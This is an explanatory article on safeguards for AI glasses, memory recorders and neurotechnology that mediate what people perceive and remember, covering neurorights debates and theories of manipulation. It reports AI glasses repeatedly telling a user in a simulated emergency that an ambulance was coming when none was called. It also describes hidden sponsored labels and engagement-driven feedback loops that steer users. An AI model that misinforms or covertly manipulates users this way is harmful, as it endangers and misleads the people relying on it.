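# Safeguards for AI systems that mediate what people perceive and remember

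## What these systems do and where they can mislead

A mediating system is an AI system that selects, alters or stores what a person perceives or later recalls. Examples include glasses that name the shops along a street, a phone filter that smooths a face during a video call, a clip-on recorder that summarises meetings, and a headset that converts brain signals into an attention score. These products come from different industries and often fall under different laws, but each stands between a person and something they would otherwise see, hear or remember unaided.

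Newspapers, maps and photographs have long shaped what people perceive and remember. But a reader can check a map against the street, while a mediating system may supply both the map and the view of the street. It also works continuously, can adapt to one person, and can keep a record that the person later consults as proof of what happened. Safeguards for these systems are the design features, legal duties and outside checks that limit the harm when a system is wrong or when someone uses it to steer the person who relies on it.

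### Three families of device

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated sights or sounds to a person's perception of their real surroundings. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which went on sale in the United States in September 2025, have a small screen in the right lens for messages, captions of nearby speech and walking directions. Camera filters are also a form of AR. Snapchat's Lenses, for example, reshape a face or replace a background before the picture reaches the phone's screen. Many AI glasses have no screen and reply through a speaker near the ear. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, Google plans to start selling glasses on 10 December 2026 that let the wearer ask Gemini, its AI agent, about things in front of the camera. In a demonstration, a reporter had Gemini suggest a drink from a list of ingredients on a table.

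Memory aids record a person's experience and later retrieve, summarise or reconstruct it. The Plaud Note, a voice recorder about the size of a bank card, attaches to the back of a phone, and its software transcribes and summarises conversations. BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that device makers are also trying pins and pendants, partly to get past public unease about wearable cameras. Camera glasses are also memory aids if they keep what they record and answer questions about it later.

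Neurotechnology records or changes the activity of the nervous system. Emotiv's Insight headset measures electrical activity through five sensors on the scalp, and the company's software converts the signal into scores for states such as focus and stress. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the Ethics Advice Mechanism for the European Commission, warns that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states and shape thinking through feedback loops, in which a system measures a person's reaction and adjusts its next output in response. The statement also describes many of these capabilities as unevenly developed, and current neural decoding abilities vary considerably between devices.

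Sales of AI glasses have grown quickly. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes Ray-Bans with Meta, says it sold 7 million pairs in 2025. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026), from the research firm Counterpoint, reports that shipments in the first half of 2026 were 263% higher than a year earlier and that 96% were models without a display. Meta had a 94% share of those models, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Meta therefore accounted for about 90% of all AI glasses shipped, so its decisions about recording lights, answers and storage affect most wearers.

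IDC, another research firm, counts more kinds of device and finds slower growth. 钛媒体's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026) gives IDC's total for the first half of 2026, including headsets, as 7.114 million units, up 70.5% from a year earlier. For the second quarter, TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) gives 2.494 million audio and camera glasses, 505,000 glasses with displays, and 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets. IDC defines "augmented reality" more narrowly than the definition above, and its *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) puts that class at 1.9% of the market for headsets and display glasses, or roughly 20,000 units in the quarter. Demand may be cooling. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reports that sales of Meta's Ray-Bans slowed in the third quarter.

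Most people who wear AI glasses in late 2026 have a device that can listen, take photos and speak but cannot overlay images on what they see. Their risk comes from spoken answers and stored recordings. Visual overlays affect fewer people, though IDC reports that shipments of display glasses rose 75.7% in a year.

### Five steps from the street to the answer

Suppose someone walks down an unfamiliar street wearing AI glasses with a camera, a microphone and a small display. The display labels the shopfronts as a pharmacy, a bank and a café, and shows the café's customer rating. The next day the wearer asks, "What did I see there?", and the glasses answer from the record. This is close to what current products do. Between the street and that answer, the glasses go through five steps: sense, interpret, select or alter, present, and store. Filters, recorders and brain headsets go through much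 the same steps.

These systems lose information even at the sensing stage. To save battery, the camera in a pair of smart glasses may take a frame only every few seconds and miss a doorway that the wearer glanced at. If an engineer lowers the frame rate, the glasses can later report less. The record doesn't mark the moments the camera missed, so the wearer gets no sign that anything is missing. A clip-on recorder can also miss a quiet speaker at the far end of the table, and a scalp sensor with poor contact may pass on noise that the software treats as brain activity.

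Interpretation turns the signal into a claim about the world, so that a green cross becomes "pharmacy". A provider can replace the underlying model overnight, or lower the confidence the software requires before it names something, without changing how the label looks. Protective features can also affect interpretation. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction, indicator lights and encrypted data among the protections on Google's glasses. KSL explains that the redaction applies to images before they reach Gemini, but not to the photos and videos a wearer saves. Two versions of one scene can therefore exist, one with faces and one without, and an answer about who was standing outside a café would depend on which version the software used.

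If the software recognises forty things on a street and the display has room for six labels, some rule has to pick the six, and the wearer seldom sees that rule. It might favour the nearest shops, the best rated, or the ones that pay. A filter goes further and replaces part of the picture. Omission is harder to notice than replacement because the wearer would need to know the baseline, which is what they would have perceived, remembered or chosen without the feature under test. Someone who follows a label to one café may never notice a second one next door.

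How a system presents information can change the wearer's judgement even when none of the information is false. "Pharmacy" and "probably a pharmacy" may rest on the same model output, but only the second gives the wearer a reason to check. Size, colour and timing also matter. For example, wearers are likely to look first at a label that appears a second before the others. An overlay that stays fixed to a building as the wearer moves can also come to seem like part of the building (see the section on augmented reality).

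What the wearer can retrieve the next morning depends on whether the glasses stored the full video, a handful of frames, or only the text of the labels. A provider can also delete old footage or run a newer model over it, and anyone with sufficient access can edit it. If only the labels survive, the answer to "What did I see there?" cannot include the unlabelled café, and it will repeat a mistaken "pharmacy" as fact. To answer, the system interprets, selects and presents the record again, using any mistakes from the first pass as evidence.

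The wearer's own memory offers only a weak check on the answer. The labels steered the wearer's attention during the event, so the memory and the record partly share a source. People also rebuild an event when they recall it, using fragments, general knowledge of how such events usually go, and whatever they have learned since. In a study published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story, and they replaced strange details with familiar ones, turning canoes into boats. A picture or summary that arrives after the event can also supply details, which the person may later remember as their own. Psychologists call this a false memory, a sincere recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently, and they have produced it in experiments with edited images.

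### Reading and changing

Emotiv's headset only reads signals from the brain, while a deep brain stimulator can also send them. Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, which US regulators approved for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, records activity around an electrode in the brain and adjusts its electrical pulses as that activity changes. The same distinction applies to devices outside the body. A voice recorder only collects information during a meeting, but once its owner opens the summary, it begins to affect what they will remember. Glasses without a display don't change the light that reaches the eye, but a spoken "the café on your left is better" changes where the wearer looks.

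Functions that read information about a person and functions that change what the person perceives or recalls need different safeguards. A system that only reads can expose a person, for instance when an employer receives a worker's attention scores. Limits on collection and access address much of that risk, but they do little about a misleading label. If a function changes perception or recall, someone also has to measure what people see, believe or remember with it on and with it off.

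Many products will combine the two. If the glasses track how long the wearer looks at each label, and the software then favours the style that held the gaze longest, the resulting feedback loop shifts the labels towards whatever holds that wearer's attention. This can happen without any employee of the provider choosing a label.

### Error and deliberate influence

The Dutch regulator for privacy and AI, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested six models of AI camera glasses sold in the Netherlands (Hart van Nederland, *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen*, 2026). In a simulated emergency, a user asked one pair for advice on resuscitation. The glasses replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. The regulator pointed out that a real user might then see no need to call the emergency number, and it advised consumers against buying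 such glasses. The test shows that a plain error can be as dangerous as manipulation, but it does not show how common the fault is, because the regulator tested only six models and did not name them.

No one had a motive to produce that reply. In deliberate influence, a party arranges the output to affect the user's beliefs or choices in a particular way. The wearer may be unable to tell an unintended error from deliberate influence. For example, the second café may lack a label because the software could not read its sign, or because the first café paid for the spot.

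Consistently skewed labels are a reason to suspect deliberate bias, but they do not prove it. A model that reads Latin script better than Arabic script will miss the same shops every day, even if nobody intended it. To distinguish deliberate from accidental bias, an investigator needs evidence from outside the device, such as sponsorship contracts, ranking rules, and the provider's record of why it made a change. Feedback loops don't fit well in either category, because the provider chose the goal (longer looks, more purchases) but not the methods the software uses to reach it.

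The remedies also differ. Accuracy tests and honest signs of uncertainty reduce error, while deliberate influence calls for disclosure, limits on who may pay for what, and sometimes a ban. Plenty of deliberate influence is welcome, though. Few wearers would object if a provider made its glasses flash a warning about an approaching tram, even though the provider intends the warning to change what they do next. The section on ordinary and undue influence discusses which kinds count as undue.

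### Who has an interest in the output

Seven parties have a stake in what a mediating system shows or keeps, and they differ widely in how much of the process they can access.

| Party | Interest | Where the party can act |
|---|---|---|
| User | Accurate help and a reliable record | Settings, the choice to record, deletion |
| Bystander (someone whom another person's device records or alters) | Control over their own image, voice and words | Almost nowhere, apart from objecting in person |
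| Provider | Sales, frequent use, data, low costs | All five steps |
| Sponsor | Attention and purchases | Selection and presentation, through payments to the provider |
| Employer | Productivity, safety, oversight of staff | Choice of device, settings, access to stored material |
| State | Public safety and law enforcement, in some places surveillance or propaganda | Rules for providers, legal demands for records |
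| Intruder | Money, blackmail, sabotage | Any step with a security flaw, stored records above all |

Bystanders have the least control, and a recording light does not give them much more. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, told CNN that an alert about nearby smart glasses can be "weirdly disempowering" because the person who receives it has no obvious next step. In the same report, published by KSL, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, said that someone may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, and that a worker may not want to confront a boss. Some venues protect bystanders by restricting the glasses. BNN Bloomberg reports that the British pub chain Wetherspoon is one of them.

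One person or body can also hold two of these positions at once. An employee who wears company glasses in a warehouse is a user, but the employer picks the settings and may read the record. A user who filters a friend's face, or edits a recording before sharing it, has the same kind of power over a bystander that a provider has over the user. The state writes and enforces the safeguards, and its police may want the footage those safeguards protect. Providers hold the widest powers and publish most of the information about how their products behave. Google, for example, says it does not use camera data from its glasses for advertising or to train its models, but a wearer cannot check this from the glasses themselves.

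## Cognitive liberty and the case for rights over the mind

Providers decide most of what a mediating system shows and keeps. Legal scholars have asked for about 25 years what claims users could make against providers. Most of this work starts from cognitive liberty, a person's claim to control their own mental processes.

### From drug policy to brain data

The American lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia coined the term "cognitive liberty" around 2000. They ran a small non-profit, the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, and worried mainly about drug laws and forced treatment. Boire filed a brief in *Sell v. United States*, the Supreme Court case on when the government may forcibly medicate a defendant to make him fit for trial. Sententia divided the idea into two rules, that people should not be forced to use drugs or devices that act on the brain, and that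 they should not be banned from using them as long as they don't harm others.

Boire and Sententia were largely concerned with interference by the state, while the German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel gave more attention to companies and private individuals. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they proposed a new criminal offence for severe interference with another person's mind. They treated direct interventions, such as drugs or brain stimulation, more strictly than indirect ones, such as arguments and advertising, because people perceive indirect interventions and can to some extent resist them. A false label on a shopfront reaches the wearer through the eyes, so the wearer would get the weaker protection against it.

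Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, draws the boundary more widely. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), she defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. She told Thought Economics that people are "very porous now" to every technology designed to interpret and change how they think and feel, not only neurotechnology. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports her view that biometric data deserve stronger protection whenever someone uses them to infer a mental state. On that view, glasses that track a wearer's gaze to infer interest raise the same issue as a headset that measures brain signals.

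### Two lists of rights

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind against neurotechnology. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed four. They narrowed cognitive liberty to the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They also proposed a right to mental privacy, which would protect people from having their mental states read or inferred without permission. It would cover both brain activity and recordings of it, including signals the person cannot control.

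Mental integrity means protection against unwanted changes to one's mental states or abilities. Ienca and Andorno argue that an act threatens it only if the act directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's sense of remaining the same person over time, and they do not require harm for an act to threaten it. They cite a study in which more than half of patients with deep brain stimulators described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery.

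The other list grew out of a *Nature* article that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and 24 colleagues published later in 2017. Yuste then built a campaign, now the Neurorights Foundation, that helped shape Chile's constitutional amendment (see the section on Chile). Yuste, Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann set out five rights in the Horizons article *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021). Yuste keeps the same five in *NeuroRights* (2025).

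| Ienca and Andorno | Yuste, Genser and Herrmann | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Agency: freedom of thought and free will to choose one's actions | Refusing a technology, as against protecting choice in general |
| Mental privacy | Mental privacy | Ienca and Andorno spell out that it covers unrecorded brain activity |
| Mental integrity | No separate right; identity includes control over mental integrity | Ienca and Andorno require harm |
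| Psychological continuity | Identity: control over one's physical and mental integrity | Sameness over time, as against control |
| None | Fair access to mental augmentation | A claim to a share of the benefits |
| None | Protection from algorithmic bias | A demand on how developers build software |

The largest disagreement is in the last two rows. The rights Ienca and Andorno propose all keep other people out of someone's mind, whereas fair access would require governments to distribute something. Ienca (2021) points out in *On Neurorights* that algorithmic bias also arises in finance and chatbots, where nobody measures a brain.

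The wording of the five neurorights has also varied. Bublitz (2022) reports in *Novel Neurorights* that the campaign's website promised "ultimate control" over one's decisions under the heading of free will, and described identity as protection for "the sense of self". A judge could reach different results depending on whether they used the wording on the website or in the *Horizons* article.

### The argument and its premises

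Supporters of neurorights put their case in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. Control of one's own mind underlies other freedoms.
2. Technology can now reach the mind directly.
3. Existing rights leave gaps in protection against that technology.
4. So the law needs new rights, or restatements of old ones.

Sententia called control over one's consciousness the "necessary substrate" of almost every other freedom. In extreme cases this is hard to deny, since a vote means little if someone else has installed the preference behind it. Ienca and Andorno go further and argue that because cognitive liberty underlies other liberties, it cannot be reduced to any existing right. That doesn't follow, because freedom of thought has been described in the same way and is already a recognized right. US Supreme Court Justice Benjamin Cardozo called it the indispensable condition of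 nearly every other freedom in 1937, and it has been in human rights treaties for decades. Cognitive liberty may be as fundamental as its supporters believe and still be protected by an existing right.

The evidence that technology can read or influence the mind directly comes mostly from laboratories. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which researchers used a brain scanner to tell whether people secretly intended to add or subtract two numbers. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, magnetic stimulation of a frontal brain region made participants respond more favourably to criticism of their country. Yuste told Spichak that he first became concerned because his laboratory could decode the visual cortex of mice and selectively manipulate it with lasers. None of this equipment resembles a consumer headset, and in 2022 Bublitz expected it to take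 another decade for such technologies to cause widespread human rights concerns.

Attempts to control the brain with technology are older than the neurorights campaign suggests. *Neurorights in History* compares current proposals with brain-stimulation research from the 1950s to the 1970s, including the work of José Delgado, who used a radio-controlled implant to stop a charging bull in the 1960s. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein later argued that the current had made the bull turn rather than calmed it. People have overestimated this kind of control before. Since Delgado's work, however, the decoding of brain activity has improved, and companies now sell brain sensors to the public.

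Yuste, Genser and Herrmann see gaps in the official UN commentaries on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 173 parties when they wrote. Article 17 of the covenant protects privacy, and Article 18 protects freedom of thought. The three writers object that the commentary on Article 18 does not address coercion by technological means. They also correctly note that the commentary on Article 17 does not discuss the privacy of thoughts, but they are wrong that it omits technology. Under that commentary, issued in 1988, states must regulate personal information held on computers and in data banks. Bublitz replies that lawmakers word human rights broadly so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

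Criminal procedure offers better evidence of a gap. US courts let the police compel physical evidence, such as blood, but not testimony. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the evidence exists independently of the suspect's will. As Ienca and Andorno explain, a memory decoded from a scan fits neither scheme well, because investigators would collect it like a blood sample but use it like testimony. The choice of right also matters, because courts can allow exceptions to privacy, for instance with a warrant, but human rights law permits none to the inner part of freedom of thought.

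According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the UN Secretary-General warns in a report that signals recorded by a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence in court. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) lists the practices he wants states to prohibit, including compulsory brain-based lie detection and attempts to decode memories, though his recommendations do not bind governments. Nobody knows how far existing rights extend, which is a narrower problem than having no right at all.

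Much of the dispute is over whether to create new rights or reinterpret existing ones. Ienca by default treats neurorights as new interpretations of existing rights, and he requires any wholly new right to pass a test first. By 2025 he described himself to Spichak as agnostic between the two routes. *Neurorights*, a study of legal reform in Brazil and elsewhere in the global South, finds that part of the literature also regards neurorights as reconceptualised human rights. Even the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page now describes a need to "clarify and further interpret international law" as well as to set global standards. A legislature could also close some gaps with an ordinary statute. Bublitz suggests that if the EU's data protection law leaves some neural data uncovered, lawmakers could add them to its list of sensitive data.

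### The critics' case

Bublitz helped develop the concept of cognitive liberty and is also the campaign's most thorough critic. He wants the law to protect minds but thinks the five proposed rights are a poor way to do it.

He mainly objects that campaigners did not check current law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantees respect for "physical and mental integrity", and the American Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause. He considers mental privacy part of the general right to privacy, just as privacy in the bedroom is. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told Spichak that calling for new rights gives companies "a kind of a free pass", because it concedes, before anyone has tested the existing rights in court, that they do not apply.

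Ienca and Andorno answer that the drafters of the EU Charter had medicine and biology in mind, and that European law has treated mental integrity mainly as a matter of mental health. Test cases also take years. A Neurorights Foundation survey found that 29 of 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology gave the company rights that would let it sell users' data. This finding shows bad practice but doesn't establish which remedy would work. Alegre says that Europe already has laws against such exploitation and that the problem is enforcing them, since taking a technology company to court is very hard. A new right would be difficult to enforce for the same reason.

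Critics also fear that if every important interest becomes a human right, governments may take all human rights, including the old ones, less seriously. New rights also limit what an elected parliament can decide. Bublitz warns that strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research, while strong mental privacy could keep evidence from a court.

Both sides approach this problem with a test that the international lawyer Philip Alston published in 1984. A new human right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add to existing law without contradicting it, be capable of very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Ienca and Andorno hold that their four rights pass. Bublitz applies the same criteria to the campaign's five rights and concludes that all five fail. They directly disagree only about mental privacy, which Bublitz considers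 precise enough but redundant. Ienca and Andorno say little about international agreement, the one criterion that argument alone can't satisfy. They have a good precedent in genetics. In 1997 UNESCO's declaration on the human genome recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information, and older rights do not seem to have suffered.

"Free will" draws the sharpest criticism. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has ultimate control over their decisions, and Bublitz sees no reason to bring that argument into the courts. Ienca adds that free will and agency usually describe abilities, and that an ability does not by itself create duties for other people. A defender could reply that courts already interpret disputed words, such as dignity and conscience, case by case, but courts can do this because many narrower rules have developed around those words over time.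 Free will has no such history as a right. Bublitz finds a right against manipulation more promising, but says it would need a theory of what manipulation is (see the next section).

The remaining objection is that campaigners confuse the brain with the person. Bublitz calls one form of this mistake neuroessentialism, the assumption that the brain ultimately explains what people do. *Neurorights in the Constitution* finds this assumption in arguments that move from "brain activity produces our humanity" to "protecting brain activity protects humanity". Bublitz also criticises neuroexceptionalism, the belief that anything neural needs special treatment, and asks what sets neural data apart from search logs, location histories or bank records.

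Ienca and Andorno reply that people can hold back words but not brain signals, and that the data are hard to separate from the person who produces them. Brain signals can also identify people. In one study, a computer system recognised 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brain responses to a list of 75 acronyms. The Spanish legal philosopher de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, questions whether neural data can be traced to an individual in the way DNA can. Telling 45 cooperative volunteers apart is much easier than finding one person in a population. Nor are these properties unique to brain signals, since faces also identify people and pupils also widen involuntarily. The replies are therefore a good argument for protecting involuntary signals in general, which is close to Farahany's position, but a weaker one for singling out the brain.

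### Devices that never touch the brain

Most people who use mediating systems wear glasses or carry a recorder, so a right that covers only direct interference with the brain would do little for them. Ienca and Andorno's test for mental integrity has this limit because it requires direct manipulation of neural signals. A false label on a display may be shown without the user's consent and cause harm, but it does not meet that requirement.

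Their right to psychological continuity reaches further, covering subliminal advertising. They cite a marketing company that tested stimuli lasting less than 30 milliseconds, too short for conscious perception. These stimuli enter through the eye, as a label does, so the right's scope depends on whether the viewer can notice and resist the influence, not on contact with the brain. Ienca has since described a broader definition of cognitive liberty that includes manipulation through social media.

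A more ambitious argument starts from the claim that some devices are already part of the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say we should call a process outside the head thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head.

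Clark and Chalmers do not claim that every tool is part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it to hand, finds entries easily, trusts them automatically, and consciously accepted each one in the past, though they doubt that this last condition is necessary. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If they are right, a company that changes entries in Otto's notebook is altering his memory.

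A voice recorder that someone wears all day and trusts comes close to Otto's notebook. But it stores remarks its owner never noticed, and its software turns them into a summary the owner never approved. Live labels on glasses fit the argument badly. The wearer is learning the information for the first time, as a tourist does from a guide, so the device isn't storing a belief the wearer already had.

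Other philosophers reject the thesis. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that Clark and Chalmers confuse a tool that affects thinking with a part of thinking. They say that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas ink marks have only the meaning people assign them. Clark has answered that a single neuron has no thoughts of its own either, so the test should be what the whole system does. Robert Rupert (2004) objects that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack, such as old associations interfering with new ones, and that we lose nothing by saying that people think with the help of tools.

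The objection that matters most in practice comes from Kim Sterelny (2004), who notes that other people can access external records and tamper with them. Users therefore have reason to check these records in a way they seldom check their own memories. This is especially true of AI glasses, because the provider can change both the record and the software that reads it. Taken literally, the thesis would also go too far. If a phone were part of its owner's mind and freedom of thought allowed no exceptions, the police could never search it.

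In *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy offers a way to avoid the dispute. The weaker of his two principles holds that we should object to changes in a person's external tools to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to them. Suppose someone falsely remembers signing a contract because another party altered the record. The person did not agree to the change, could not detect it, and will act on it. These are reasons to object whether the change was made with an electrode or an edited video. This principle seems the better foundation for safeguards because it covers recorders and glasses without courts having to decide where the mind ends. It also leaves phone searches to ordinary privacy law, since a search alone doesn't change what the owner believes.

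### Freedom to change one's own mind

Sententia's two rules protect people who want to alter their minds as well as people who do not, and Bublitz's early definition of cognitive liberty included both protections. The freedom to alter one's own mind has fared worse in court. In Britain, Casey Hardison faced charges for producing LSD and DMT and argued that the European Convention's guarantee of freedom of thought protected control over one's "interior environment". The court disagreed, and he received a 20-year sentence. By contrast, Pillay argues in *The International Journal of Human Rights* that cognitive liberty could support a more just drug policy.

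Ienca and Andorno avoid this dispute by defending only the right to refuse. This makes their proposal easier to enact, but it does not protect the wish to change. A law against altering memories, for example, could stop a malicious editor, but also a widower who wants his memory aid to leave photographs of the hospital out of its daily summaries. Bublitz makes a similar point about the campaign's suggestion to model rules for neural data on the ban on selling organs. He asks why a company should not buy recordings from willing customers to improve a brain-controlled game.

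One person's freedom can also put pressure on another. If half of an office uses glasses that recall every client's name, a colleague who refuses them may lose a promotion, despite having a formal right to refuse. Fair access to augmentation would let poorer workers keep up, but it could make refusal harder because everyone would have the device. Some people cannot choose for themselves. Ienca and Andorno imagine a child whose brain implant controls the symptoms of a disorder but causes a distressing change of personality. If the child's representatives keep the implant because the symptoms have improved, they may be violating the child's psychological continuity.

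Consent resolves many of these conflicts, since the law can permit changes that people choose and forbid those that others impose. It works less well when a person's wishes change. Suppose a recovering drinker tells his glasses to blur every bar and bottle, and six weeks later, on a Friday night, tells them to stop. Obeying at once respects his current wish but overrides the one he formed when he was thinking clearly. Enforcing a one-day delay arguably extends his control if he chose the delay when he set up the filter, but it is an imposition if the provider chose it without asking him.

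## Telling undue influence from ordinary influence

Philosophers have offered several theories of manipulation that could support the right Bublitz suggests. They broadly agree that giving someone a reason they can weigh is acceptable, and that threatening them until they have no tolerable alternative is coercion. They disagree about the cases in between, which include most of what a mediating system does to its user, such as brightening a label or giving a reassuring summary.

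### Four accounts of manipulation

On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, because the target thinks about both. If it is widened to cover every non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview. This view also fits mediating systems badly, because a wearer who picks a café for the inflated rating on its label has reasoned well from a false premise.

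Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Influence can be open even if the person doesn't understand the psychology involved. Smokers know roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, so the picture is not hidden influence. It would be hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for it to move smokers towards drink.

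They also imagine a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, she knows what they are doing, and the decision to drink is still hers. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober, they have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she should not drink.

This account suits AI glasses, since Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to eyeglasses, which people look through and stop noticing. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not always hidden. In one example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she sees advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them, yet starts to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues would reply that someone who sees the influence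 either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and has simply acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire well, because nobody forced her and the advertisements seem to have worked by repetition rather than by offering a reason.

Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, even if they sometimes fail. Reviewers need this definition because they often have to judge a feature before many people have used it.

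The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. The ideal for attention explains what can be wrong with a label that is accurate but too bright. Open pressure is a counterexample to this account, since a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. In 2025 Noggle answered that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this answer is convincing. A parent who buys the phone to get a month without nagging may be making a sensible choice rather than a mistake.

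In Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and is indifferent to whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. A company that tunes its labels only to hold the wearer's gaze fits this description even if it never lies. So do parents of toddlers, who often use whatever works because the child cannot yet follow reasons. Klenk accepts this result because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. His position is consistent, but it does not give regulators a way to tell acceptable manipulation from the rest.

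A reviewer does not have to decide which account of undue influence is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

### What the law looks at

The UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief took a similar approach. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, starts from the fact that people influence one another's thoughts constantly, as when parents coax children to eat healthily or companies advertise. He proposes four factors for deciding, case by case, when influence becomes impermissible manipulation:

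- Consent: whether the person agreed to the practice, openly or tacitly, and whether that agreement was free and informed.
- Concealment: whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence, for instance because an advertisement carries a label.
- Unequal power: whether the influencer uses a stronger position to promote one narrative and exclude others, and whether the recipient can readily change or appeal this.
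- Harm: whether the influence aims at harm or causes it.

Shaheed lets the weight of each factor vary. Unequal power might matter most when software filters what children see, while a finding that a parent exerted undue influence might require harm. He reports that some commentators consider harm essential, while others treat it only as an aggravating factor. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it (see the section on laws outside Chile).

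He gives no rule for combining the factors, though much would depend on such a rule. Freedom of thought allows no exceptions. In *The right to freedom of thought*, O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) warn that it would therefore always override another person's freedom of speech when the two conflict, and that enforcing it could discourage people from speaking. The factors are therefore safer as a guide to reviewing products than as a definition of a human rights violation.

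English courts have a much older doctrine called undue influence, which lets a person reverse a gift or contract. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given large sums to the superior of her religious sisterhood, whose rules forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. The superior had kept none of the money for herself, but the Court of Appeal held that the woman could still have recovered what remained of it if she had not waited too long after leaving the sisterhood.

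The House of Lords restated the doctrine of undue influence in 2001. If one person trusts another with their affairs and then enters a transaction that calls for an explanation, a court can infer undue influence unless the trusted party shows that the person decided freely. Independent advice can help show this. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, the law presumes influence without separate proof of trust.

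The doctrine of undue influence deals with gifts and contracts, so it would not cover a misleading label on a display. Its treatment of proof is still worth borrowing, because a wearer has little way of showing why one café stood out, while the provider holds the evidence.

### A test in five questions

A reviewer can combine these ideas by asking five questions about each feature:

1. Does the provider disclose the influence? Users should know its purpose and who paid for it, but they do not need a lesson in psychology.
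2. Did the user choose it? Buying the glasses does not count as choosing every effect they produce.
3. Whose goal does it serve? It may be the user's, or that of a provider, sponsor, employer or government.
4. Can the user notice and undo it? Users should be able to tell when the effect is on, switch it off and recover the baseline.
5. Would the user endorse it once told?

The question about endorsement follows Susser and colleagues, who hold that people act autonomously if, when asked, they could give rough reasons for their actions that they accept as their own. Being able to undo an influence also protects people against open pressure, which disclosure alone does not stop. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) makes this argument in a design framework for augmented and virtual reality, where users can always contest or override what the software does.

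Good evidence about whether informed users endorse an influence on their beliefs, memories or choices should decide whether it is undue. Without such evidence, a reviewer should presume that an influence is ordinary if it is open and easy to undo, as labelled advertisements and most safety warnings are, even if the user never asked for it. If the influence is hidden or hard to undo, and the user did not knowingly choose that effect, the reviewer should presume that it is undue until the provider shows that informed users endorse it. The more the effect serves someone other than the user, the stronger that proof should be.

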